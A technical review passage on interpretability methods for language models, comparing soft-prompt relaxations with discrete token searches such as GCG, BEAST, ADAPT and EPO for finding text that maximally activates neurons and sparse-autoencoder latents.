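One weakness of the reply is its premise that networks never receive such vectors. This holds for BERT reading text, but people now routinely feed language models vectors that belong to no token. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) confirms that soft prompts made of such vectors can be very effective. Models that accept images or sound often receive such vectors too. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) connected speech encoders to language models by training one linear layer and leaving everything else frozen. Gemma 3 4B then got 2.98%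 of words wrong when transcribing clean recordings, compared with 4.05% for the speech model's own decoder. Gemma 3 had seen images in training, but the method also worked with Gemma 2 2B, which had seen only text.

The speech vectors are far from every token embedding in the vocabulary. In Gemma 2 2B, their median cosine similarity to the closest token is between 0.120 and 0.135, compared with 0.628 between a token and its closest neighbour. Baeumel and colleagues' vectors were about as far from the tokens in BERT. The models and vocabularies differ, so the match deserves little weight, but it does mean that a low cosine similarity doesn't prove a vector is meaningless to the network.

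A vector outside the vocabulary counts as a possible input only if something connected to the network can produce it. Kielian and colleagues found that the vectors from two speech encoders formed two separate groups, with almost no neighbours in common and almost none among the tokens. Linear maps between language models that they fitted on tokens or text failed completely on speech. A text-only model receives only tokens, while a model with a speech adapter also receives whatever the adapter produces, so a faithful account of a neuron in the second model has to include its response to speech vectors. A vector that gradient ascent found for a neuron in BERT is neither a token nor the output of an adapter, and we mostly learn from its activation how the neuron's function behaves on inputs that nobody gives the model.

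### Prompt waywardness

Suppose, though, that an optimized vector does land close to a real word. One might then expect the word to say something about what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this by trying to make the two disagree. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, and added a second term to the loss:

task loss + γ × (mean squared distance from the prompt's vectors to the embeddings of a chosen text).

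The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the task; 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. With γ = 0.01, the prompts projected almost exactly to the chosen text and still performed the task. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9% on average, with a word overlap of 98%. On four of the five tasks, the overlap could reach at least 94% with a relative accuracy loss of 2% or less. On the fifth, sorting questions by type of answer, the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. One prompt that sorted news by topic with 89.2% accuracy projected to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and another prompt projected to a line of C++ code.

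Prompts forced to project to a correct description of their task lost roughly 1.5% accuracy, about the same as prompts forced to project to irrelevant text, so being near the right words gave no measurable help. Projecting to irrelevant text with little loss of accuracy was harder for very short prompts of four tokens and easier in larger models. On film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% and the largest lost 0.2%.

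Part of the explanation is that nearest-token projection divides the embedding space into cells, one for each token. Every vector in a cell projects to the same token, but a deep network can behave very differently across the cell. This happens even in the toy example, where (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) both project to A but score 0.9 and −0.9, while A itself scores 0.

Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, so their result proves that such prompts exist and are easy to find, but not that ordinary optimization ends up at one. The BERT experiment shows that it can, since nobody pushed those vectors toward the wrong words and the closest word was still wrong for nearly every neuron. A projection is therefore at best a candidate explanation, and one has to run the projected text through the network and measure f again. If the activation is high, the text is evidence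 about the feature regardless of how it was found, but if the activation collapses, the text doesn't explain why the vector succeeded. PEZ avoids this problem because it measures the score at real tokens throughout.

### Reading a vector without the nearest token

Most later work accepts that the nearest token is the wrong thing to look at. Bailey et al. (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language, and warned that direct comparisons may mislead. How interpretable a vector appears also depends heavily on what it is compared with. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, studied the vectors that carry image patches into 15 vision-language models, both at the input and in later layers. An AI judge found 32% of them interpretable when they were compared with token embeddings,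 and 68% when they were compared with the model's internal representations of words in real captions. Vectors that look like nonsense in the first comparison can therefore be readable in the second, and it would be worth trying the second on activation-maximizing vectors.

Another approach is to have the model describe the vectors in words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run a model on a soft prompt, copy the hidden states from one layer, and insert them into a second run after several examples of task descriptions. The model then generates a description. For a prompt trained on news topics, one output was a request for the topic of an article, and it listed the four correct classes (technology, business, sports and world). The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks. But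 the results depend heavily on the choice of source and target layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 combinations, and most produce nonsense, according to Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*.

They instead trained a copy of the model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions, using pairs of the two. On new tasks, the translations used as prompts scored 0.22 on average, measured by overlap with the correct answers, against 0.70 for the soft prompts. That is 32% of the original performance, compared with 13% for the layer-copying method. Human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so much of what a soft prompt does apparently can't be achieved with a short instruction, however good the translation. The translator also learned from descriptions of what each task is, so its translations can't explain how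 the vectors get the model to do the task.

The gap is sometimes narrower. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), when a vision-language model was asked what its soft tokens meant, it gave the closest text token, usually the space token from which training had started. Asking it instead to describe the objects in images while the soft tokens were active, and then summarizing the descriptions, produced a text prompt that recovered 12.5 of the 14.7 points gained by the best soft prompts.

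All these methods rely on the vectors making the model do something it can describe, such as sorting news or detecting objects. A vector that maximizes one neuron may not do this. A fluent description of such a vector would need the same check as a projected token, which is to test whether text that fits the description activates the neuron.

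## Searching directly over tokens

A discrete search scores only sequences of real tokens, so it loses no activation to rounding or projecting vectors back into text. But Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁴ ten-token sequences, and even a search that changes one token at a time has about 2.56 million possible swaps at every step. The methods in this section test between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of prompts in a whole run, so their results depend heavily on how they choose which prompts to test.

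A search can test every token in the vocabulary at one position at a time. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) does this to find prompts that make a language model predict a chosen next word. Its greedy method keeps a given text fixed, tries every token directly in front of it, and keeps the best one. It then repeats this in front of the token it just added. A single-token prompt found this way is guaranteed to be optimal. Each further token took one to four minutes with a seven-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. The greedy method generally beat the gradient-guided search described below on prompts of up to three tokens, but did worse on longer ones, probably because it never reconsiders a token, and the best token on its own may not be part of the best combination.

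### Estimating the effect of a swap

Most methods use the gradient to narrow down the choice. Suppose the current token at some position has the embedding u and a possible replacement has the embedding v. Let d = v − u be the difference, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the embedding at that position. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of the swap:

f(new) − f(old) = d · g + ½ dᵀHd + …

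where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Keeping only the first term gives the first-order estimate

f(new) − f(old) ≈ (v − u) · g.

The straight-through estimator relies on this same extrapolation. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to rank single-character swaps in a text. The paper writes the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which gives the same number. A swap subtracts 1 from the old token's entry and adds 1 to the new token's entry, so the estimate is the gradient's entry for the new token minus its entry for the old one.

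One forward and one backward pass through the network give g at every position, and multiplying g by the embedding matrix gives estimates for all 2.56 million swaps. Exact values would take a forward pass for each swap. Since u · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, one can rank the replacements there by v · g alone.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, used the same estimate to sample from discrete distributions, and their analysis helps explain when it works. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the estimate is off by at most ½L‖d‖², so it is accurate when f is smooth and the swap is short. For a simple physical model of weakly interacting magnets, they prove that a sampler guided by the estimates is at least 67% as efficient per step as one that uses exact differences. For a language model, L is hard to bound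 and the swaps are long. For half of Gemma 2 2B's tokens, even the most similar replacement turns the embedding by about 51 degrees or more.

In the toy example, the gradient at A is (0, 1). The feature is quadratic, so the expansion has only two terms and we can see exactly what the estimate leaves out:

| Swap from A | First-order estimate | Second-order term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| to B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
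| to C | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The estimate ranks C, the right answer, last, below even keeping A. The straight-through estimator uses such predictions without checking them, but a discrete search can check them by running the network on the new token, which here shows that B scores 0. The check doesn't help if the search tests only the token with the best estimate, because it will test B from A and A from B, but never C. A swap to a randomly chosen token would find C half the time. In practice, searches therefore make a long list of candidates and pick from it at random.

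### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) was an early method that combined the estimate with an exact check. The researchers wanted to find out what language models already know without further training. Their search takes one position at a time, picks the 10 to 100 tokens with the best estimates, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. In one experiment, they added the same few optimized tokens to every film review and had the model RoBERTa fill in a blank after them. With the tokens "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

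Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from 2023, considers all positions in every round. To maximize a feature, it works as follows:

1. Start from a prompt of n tokens, usually random ones.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards once to estimate the effect of every swap.
3. For each position, list the k tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
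5. Run the network on all the copies and measure f.
6. Continue from the copy with the highest f and go back to step 2, until the planned number of iterations is over.

In the toy example, a list with k = 3 contains the whole vocabulary, and each copy has a one in three chance of testing C. At least one of ten copies will test C about 98% of the time. With a real vocabulary, k is far too small to guarantee that the list contains a particular token.

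The original prompt is not among the copies, so the activation can fall from one iteration to the next, and one has to record the best prompt so far. Settings vary widely. Cardoso and colleagues used k = 512 and 32 copies for 50 iterations, and optimized six prompts of ten tokens in parallel. They therefore tested at most 9,600 prompts per feature, fewer than 0.4% of the swaps available at a single step. *What's the Magic Word?* used k = 128 and 768 copies for 34 iterations, or about 26,000 tests for one prompt, which took roughly two minutes with a seven-billion-parameter model.

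GCG's prompts usually look like gibberish, but an experiment in *Prompts have evil twins* suggests that the nonsensical parts matter as well as the few sensible words. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) generated 100 documents from an ordinary prompt, then used GCG to search for another prompt that made those documents as probable as possible. For "Describe the star formation process", they found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". They compared each prompt's outputs with the original's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 4.4 for the gibberish and 16.3 for GPT-4's guess at the original, "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

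They expected a few related tokens like "stars" to account for most of each prompt's effect. To test this, they replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the outputs more than it did with ordinary prompts, so the strange tokens matter too. Their prompts were meant to reproduce a model's behaviour, which depends on many features at once, so a prompt that maximizes a single latent may well contain more filler.

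### Beam search and the last token

Beam search avoids gradients and builds the prompt from left to right. BEAST (2024) keeps a set of k₁ unfinished prompts, called the beam. For each one, it samples k₂ possible next tokens from the language model's predictions and appends them. It then scores all the extended prompts and keeps the best k₁. Cardoso and colleagues ran it with k₁ = 128 and k₂ = 32 for ten steps, testing up to about 41,000 prompts. Each test takes little compute because it needs no backward pass and the forward pass that scores a prompt also supplies the predictions for its next token.

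Appending tokens causes a problem because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last position, which each new token takes over. At each step, the search chooses prompts by the activation at their last token, but at the next step that token is only context for another one. The search also can't improve earlier tokens. Suppose a latent fires only on the token "foo". Once the search has found "foo", it can keep the activation high only by appending another "foo", so it produces "foo foo foo". A single "foo" after a better-chosen context might activate the latent more.

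The greedy method in *What's the Magic Word?* avoids this problem because it adds tokens on the left, so the end of the text stays in place. This direction is more natural for a feature read at the last token. But with Gemma, testing the whole vocabulary would take 256,000 evaluations per added token, more than six times as many as BEAST uses for an entire prompt.

### How ADAPT combines the two

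ADAPT, which Cardoso and colleagues designed for language-model features, starts with a beam search instead of GCG's random prompt, then refines the results with swaps. The search begins with 5,000 one-token sequences and maintains three separate beams of 30 prompts, with 32 candidates for each prompt. Some candidates add a likely next token to the end of the prompt, and others insert a token at a random place inside it, sampled from the model's predictions for that place. An insertion can improve the context while keeping the same last token, which BEAST can't do. Each beam passes its best prompts from any step to the swap stage, so some may be shorter than the target length of ten tokens.

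The main loop runs for 25 iterations. In each iteration, ADAPT chooses between two kinds of mutation with equal probability:

- A GCG swap replaces a token with one of the 512 that have the highest gradient estimates at that position.
- A logit swap replaces it with a token sampled from the language model's own predictions, given the text before it. If a prompt is still too short, ADAPT inserts the sampled token instead.

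The search can pick positions evenly or favour later ones, which are closer to where it measures the activation. Every prompt gets 32 candidates. A candidate's score is its activation minus a penalty for unlikely text, and this penalty grows during the run.

The rules for which prompts survive are meant to stop small variations of one prompt from filling the population. The prompts from each beam form a group, and each of the three groups has two guaranteed slots for its best prompts. Candidates from all groups compete for the free slots based on how much they improve on their own group's previous best, rather than on their score. For example, if one group's best score rises from 40 to 41 and another's from 10 to 18, the candidate with 18 has priority because it improved by 8 rather than 1. To prevent a fast-improving group from taking over, no group may have more than twice its proportional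 share of the free slots.

The population has four free slots when the next mutation is a GCG swap and 14 when it is a logit swap, which takes less compute because it needs no backward pass. The population thus alternates between 10 and 20 prompts. The user can set a point in the run after which the groups merge and only the score counts. If the groups stay separate, the run produces several independently found prompts for the same latent, which may show different aspects of it.

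### The test on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), an extension of GCG that also rewards fluency. They used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B (the running sum of layer outputs that all later layers can read). They took 81 latents from each of six layers between layer 3 and layer 25.

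They chose latents that varied in the three properties Graham and colleagues had used, and gave each property a formula. Density is the fraction of tokens on which a latent fires. Locality is the share of a latent's total activation in a text that falls on its strongest token, so it is close to 1 for a latent that responds to a single word. Diversity is the number of different strongest tokens across the top dataset examples, divided by the number of examples.

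They compared each optimized prompt with those examples using two measures. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the maximally activating example, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt has a higher activation than anything in the dataset. The activation rank is the prompt's place when ranked with the top 15 examples, from 1 (highest activation) to 16 (lowest).

The table gives the share of latents on which each method of a pair reached the higher activation:

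| Pair | First method higher | Second method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

(The two figures for ADAPT and BEAST add up to only 96.8%, perhaps because of ties.)

ADAPT beat each of the other methods on at least 70% of the latents, and human raters found its prompts easier to interpret than GCG's. But GCG beat ADAPT on nearly 30% of the latents, so anyone studying a particular latent has good reason to run both.

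The averages don't show how results differed between layers. Of the three older methods, GCG had the highest mean activation ratio in the early layers, but it got worse in later layers, where BEAST slightly overtook it. ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six layers, and its performance varied less between layers.

GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents. Cardoso and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if it ranked around fifth or better, a threshold they call arbitrary. By this standard, GCG succeeded on many latents where BEAST failed, especially in the early layers, but on hardly any where ADAPT failed.

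The way the two methods choose tokens may explain this pattern, though the benchmark doesn't test this directly. A latent in an early layer often depends on one particular token. The gradient may point to that token even if the language model would never predict it, whereas BEAST can only find tokens to which the model assigns high probability. For a latent in a late layer, the gradient passes through many more layers, so the latent is probably a less smooth function of the embeddings, which makes the first-order estimate worse. Late-layer latents also tend to depend more on meaning and context, which text sampled from a language model supplies.

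The comparison was also somewhat uneven. GCG tested at most 9,600 prompts per latent and BEAST up to 41,000. ADAPT tested about 12,000 in its main loop, plus the 5,000 starting tokens and up to 2,880 candidates at each step of its beam search. Cardoso and colleagues don't give separate running times for the four methods. GCG also had only 32 candidates per iteration, against 768 in *What's the Magic Word?*, so a larger budget might have narrowed the gap. EPO was at a disadvantage because its prompts tend to become variants of one another, while GCG's result could be the best of six independent runs.

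### Why GCG gets stuck

Thompson and colleagues had noticed that GCG and EPO often get stuck at local maxima. Cardoso and colleagues looked for the causes, starting with the gradient estimate. They took 50 latents of varied difficulty and revisited GCG's best and worst runs on each. At the prompts along these runs, they generated 64 new candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the highest gradient estimates and 64 from the language model's predictions. They then recorded the gradient rank of every candidate that raised the activation.

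Among the candidates that the gradient proposed, the tokens that helped were spread almost evenly over all 1,024 ranks, whereas an accurate estimate would have placed most of them near the top. The top ranks still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they occasionally produced very large improvements.

The improvements among the language model's candidates were distributed differently. Many had high gradient ranks, but a second cluster was at the bottom of the ranking, among the tokens with the most harmful predicted effect. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG would never have tried them, because it only samples from the top-ranked tokens. This is a good argument for ADAPT's logit swaps, which ignore the gradient and can therefore reach such tokens.

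The estimate still seems to work as a coarse filter, which is how GCG uses it when it picks at random from the top-ranked tokens. The even spread shows only that the gradient can't sort tokens within the top 1,024, which are 0.4% of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the better-ranked part.

How useful the gradient is as a coarse filter depends on the number of options. *P(Yes)* (2026) searches for ways to fill in the blanks of puzzles and other problems, using a language model's score to choose among candidate answers. Choosing changes by gradient worked better than choosing them at random for some combinations of model and problem set and worse for others, and it took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. With 256,000 tokens to choose from, random changes would rarely help, so the gradient is probably more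 useful there.

The same paper also tried an annealed relaxation of the blanks, but the best discrete search beat it in all four comparisons without checking more answers. In contrast, Skapars and colleagues had found that their relaxation did far better than a discrete search at recovering texts. Neither approach is better in general, and nobody seems to have compared a well-tuned relaxation with ADAPT on the same latents.

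GCG's results also depend on its random choice of swaps. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 latents from the later layers, most of them difficult. They defined a latent's difficulty as its dataset maximum divided by GCG's average activation over all prompts and iterations. For each latent, they ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt differed only in the random swaps, but the median gap between the best and worst of them was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. One run might reach 90% of the dataset maximum and another only 70%, and nothing in the weaker run would show that a better prompt exists.

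The starting prompt also mattered. Starting from natural text led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of the comparisons. This is weak evidence for natural text in general, because the experiment had only one prompt of each kind. Cardoso and colleagues had also picked these two prompts because they did best and worst in the main benchmark, which included the same latents.

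Melamed and colleagues found a much larger effect. Starting GCG from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt gave a better result than starting from arbitrary tokens for 90 of 100 prompts. The guess may have helped because it was about the right subject, rather than because it was natural text. ADAPT's beam search offers a similar advantage, since it selects starting prompts that already activate the latent somewhat.

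These experiments show why GCG needs better starting points, several independent attempts and a second source of candidates, all of which ADAPT provides. They don't show how much each contributes to ADAPT's results. Measuring that would require removing them one at a time, as Skapars and colleagues did with the parts of their optimizer. The beam search might account for most of the improvement, in which case the elaborate slot rules would be unnecessary.

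### Maximizing two latents at once

A discrete search can maximize any score that one can compute from a prompt, including a combination of several features. Cardoso and colleagues tried this with pairs of latents. Simply adding the two activations would let the search maximize one latent and ignore the other. They used the L₀.₁ norm instead:

f(x) = (f₁(x)^0.1 + f₂(x)^0.1)^10.

For the same total activation, the small exponent makes the score much higher when the activation is balanced across both latents than when it is concentrated in one. The score is 1,024 if both latents have an activation of 1, about 900 if the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, and only 2 if they are 2 and 0.

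Some pairs can't work. If each latent responds to a different single word, no prompt can have both words in the last position. The successful pairs consisted of one latent that responds to a particular word and one that stays active over a whole passage, or of two of the latter kind. Cardoso and colleagues give three examples, all with latents from layer 25:

| Latents | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|
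| Marvel films; "bit" and "little" | nearby Avenger/avenulla Rd Avengers is bits |
| magnets; "syn" | ul magnetism currently ( determinediuminium, syn |
| Marvel films; magnets | times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the |

In the top two prompts, the word for the narrow latent comes last, where the search measures the activation, and the words for the broad latent come earlier. The third prompt doesn't need this order because both latents respond to context. Its phrase "Stark magnet" covers both topics, since Tony Stark is a Marvel character. The paper doesn't give the activations for these prompts, so it is unclear how close each latent came to the level it reaches on its own.

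## Keeping optimized text fluent

A discrete search always returns real tokens, but GCG's score doesn't favour text that a person would write. To get more natural prompts, researchers add the λ log p(x) term of the general objective, with p(x) given by a language model. This makes the prompts easier to read, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts of them the feature responds to.

### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

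A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The mean cross-entropy of a text with tokens t₁, …, tₙ is

CE(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Thompson and colleagues search for the prompt that maximizes

f(t) − λ CE(t),

where λ is the amount of activation that the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by 1.

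The best token in the toy example can change with λ. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.495 and C has 0.01, instead of all three being equally probable. C then scores 1 − 4.61λ, while A and B each score −0.70λ. If λ is above about 0.26, the best choice is A or B, and neither activates the feature. If C had an activation of 10 instead of 1, it would remain the best choice up to a λ of about 2.6. A penalty that is right for one feature can therefore be far too strong for another.

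To find the normal range of cross-entropy, Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile, the text on which the Pythia models were trained. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation 1.1. A cross-entropy of 3.7 corresponds to a perplexity of e^3.7, or about 40, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6, roughly two standard deviations above the mean, as normal. These numbers hold only for Pythia-12B and slices of this length. Longer texts usually have a lower mean because the model has more context for the later tokens.

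A lower mean negative log-probability does not always indicate more fluent text. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model read the same sentence repeatedly. The probabilities of the repeated tokens rose quickly and then levelled off near 1. After that point, each repetition adds almost nothing to the sum of negative log-probabilities but still increases the token count n, so the mean falls. An optimizer can therefore lower the mean by producing repetitive text. *MixCE* (2023) notes that human text has a high probability under a language model, but not too high.

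High perplexity is also an imperfect sign of nonsense. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) measured the perplexity of six-token passages written by a Pythia model, without including the preceding text. Even the passages with the highest perplexity were coherent.

Cross-entropy still agrees well with human judgment when the differences are large. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences, and the ranking by average rating correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by cross-entropy. The sentences came from four methods, ranging from GPT-4o, which writes fluently, to an optimizer that often doesn't. The correlation might well be weaker within one optimizer's output.

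### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Since nobody knows the right λ for a feature in advance, Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) to use several values at once. It keeps a population of prompts in slots, each with its own penalty strength. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens. Give the eight slots values of λ from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
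2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole score, including the fluency term, and list the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and replace one token in each copy with a token from the lists.
4. Measure the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 copies. Fill each slot with the copy that scores best under that slot's λ.
5. Every 30 iterations, restart the population. Draw a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the prompt that scores best under it, and discard the others.
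6. Stop after 300 iterations.

A run tests about 77,000 prompts and took around 200 seconds on one graphics processor. GCG is the special case with one slot and λ = 0.

The same copy may fill several slots. When Thompson and colleagues required a different copy for each slot, the results were much worse. Sharing lets a good prompt found under one penalty spread to the others, but it also fills the population with closely related prompts, which the restarts are meant to counter. Results are poor right after a restart because only one prompt is left, but within ten iterations they are typically better than before at every level of fluency.

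EPO still gets stuck. In 60 runs on one neuron of Pythia-12B, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the range was 0 to 8.6.

The model that measures fluency can differ from the model under study, as long as both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to more understandable prompts, though they used Pythia-12B both to measure fluency and as the model under study.

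### A frontier for the word "dog"

The result of a run is a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was both more activating and more fluent. In one test, Thompson and colleagues looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B would predict "dog". The feature was the model's score for "dog" minus its score for the most likely other token, so a positive value means that "dog" is the top prediction. They rejected any prompt containing "dog", because the optimizer otherwise often just repeats the word. These are five of the seven prompts on the frontier, with perplexities converted to cross-entropy:

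| Cross-entropy | Score difference | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.28 | −1.58 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 4.51 | 0.97 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 5.34 | 3.24 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 5.83 | 3.59 | canine not running and shown by 1. >The |
| 8.81 | 4.57 | canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The |

Replacing "a" with "your" makes "dog" the top prediction and raises cross-entropy by only 0.23. The word "canine" then brings a further gain. After that, the search gains about one more point, but the prompt loses most of its remaining grammar. The best prompt on this frontier is the one at 4.51 for λ = 10, the one at 5.34 for λ = 1, and the one at 8.81 for λ = 0.1. A search with a single λ might have found the effect of "your" or "canine", but not both.

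### Comparison with real text

Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a dataset search in two ways, with differing results. For one neuron, they compared the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile with the prompts from 60 runs of EPO. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for text of this length, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset examples.

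They also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched 100 million tokens for the text that best matched each direction. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts did better than the dataset examples. When they counted only optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset examples did slightly better, although the two distributions were similar.

So on the random directions, EPO's lead came from text outside the normal range. The neuron may have been an easier target, and pooling 60 runs gave EPO many chances to find a good prompt. Anyone who only wants fluent text that activates a feature may do as well with a dataset search, if a large dataset is available and searching it is practical.

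### EPO on latents and personas

Thompson and colleagues didn't try EPO on the latents of sparse autoencoders, but recommended it as a next step. Other researchers did so in 2024 with GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma model, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. For a GPT-2 latent that responds to text about legalization, EPO's first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any example in about three million tokens, though this was fairly easy to beat because the dataset is small. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the prompts that activated it most only repeated the word, and the more fluent, less activating prompts were more informative.

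Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmentary, incoherent or in several languages. Saini and colleagues therefore treat cross-entropy as a measure of a prompt's closeness to the model's training data, not its readability. Starting from a short phrase like "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens made the prompts more fluent with little loss of effect.

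### Changing many tokens at once

EPO gets stuck partly because it changes only one token at a time. If a better prompt requires replacing one two-token word with another, replacing either half alone usually produces a non-word. This raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces the other half. Graham and colleagues developed two extensions that use another language model to make larger changes.

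Every 50 iterations, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o writes grammatical paraphrases of the best ones, along with new texts based on different guesses about what the feature responds to. EPO-Assist adds both to the population, and EPO continues. GPT-4o gets no description of the feature, so it has to infer the pattern from the prompts.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and gives each remaining token a 25% chance of staying. LLaDA then replaces the rest, which is about 20 tokens on average in a 36-token prompt. The method needs an activation for each token, so it works for latents but not for a goal like predicting "dog", which has only one score for the whole prompt.

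Neither extension takes much extra time. One EPO step on Gemma 2 2B takes about a second, so a run of 150 steps takes a little over two and a half minutes. LLaDA adds about 5 seconds and GPT-4o about 20.

### Results on latents

Graham and colleagues compared these methods with GCG, with maximally activating dataset examples, and with GPT-4o alone, which received the top dataset examples and an automatically generated description of the latent. They started each optimizer from three random pieces of web text and counted only results with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they based on human-written text. The lower limit excludes repetitive text, and the upper limit excludes gibberish.

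The table gives the percentage of latents on which the method in the row reached a higher activation than the one in the column:

| | EPO-Inpainting | EPO-Assist | EPO | GCG | Dataset examples | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | – | 56.0 | 60.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| EPO-Assist | 42.0 | – | 57.0 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| EPO | 37.0 | 38.0 | – | 92.4 | 95.1 | 97.3 |
| GCG | 7.6 | 5.1 | 6.3 | – | 68.8 | 82.1 |
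| Dataset examples | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 31.2 | – | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 17.9 | 17.3 | – |

The benchmark contains 205 latents, but these percentages seem to cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B, since an appendix about those latents gives nearly the same figures.

All three versions of EPO clearly beat GPT-4o and the dataset examples, but they differ much less from each other. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate over plain EPO runs from 50.5% to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting and from 47.4% to 66.3% for EPO-Assist. This is some evidence that inpainting helps, and weaker evidence that GPT-4o's rewrites do.

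EPO's large lead over dataset examples need not conflict with the results on random directions, because an upper limit of 9 is much more permissive than Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6. The last "dog" prompt in the frontier above, with its stray braces and punctuation, would pass a limit of 9 as measured by Pythia. The limit is probably even looser for these prompts, which are three times as long as the slices of the Pile, though Gemma's numbers are not directly comparable with Pythia's.

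### Rewriting a sentence in a story

Another task in the benchmark put more weight on fluency. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short stories, each with one sentence that the method could replace. The goal was to make a model predict a particular word later in the story instead of the natural one. In one story, Max packs extra water for a hike and reaches the summit "triumphant". To make the model predict "injured" instead, EPO changed the sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

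GPT-4o, which knew the desired word, did best. Among sentences in the same cross-entropy range, it beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. EPO-Assist, whose helper model didn't know the word, beat EPO on 68.8%. None of GCG's sentences fell within that range.

GPT-4o had done worse than the dataset examples on 81.3% of latents. The difference is probably that anyone can think of a reason why a hiker might get hurt, whereas a latent's description may be vague or wrong. Access to the model's gradients and activations is most useful when nobody can say in advance what the text should be about.

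Optimized text can be fluent and still reach the goal by a shortcut. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word into the sentence in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. In another story, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm, which changed the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable". Such edits barely affect fluency, so a cross-entropy penalty does little to prevent them.

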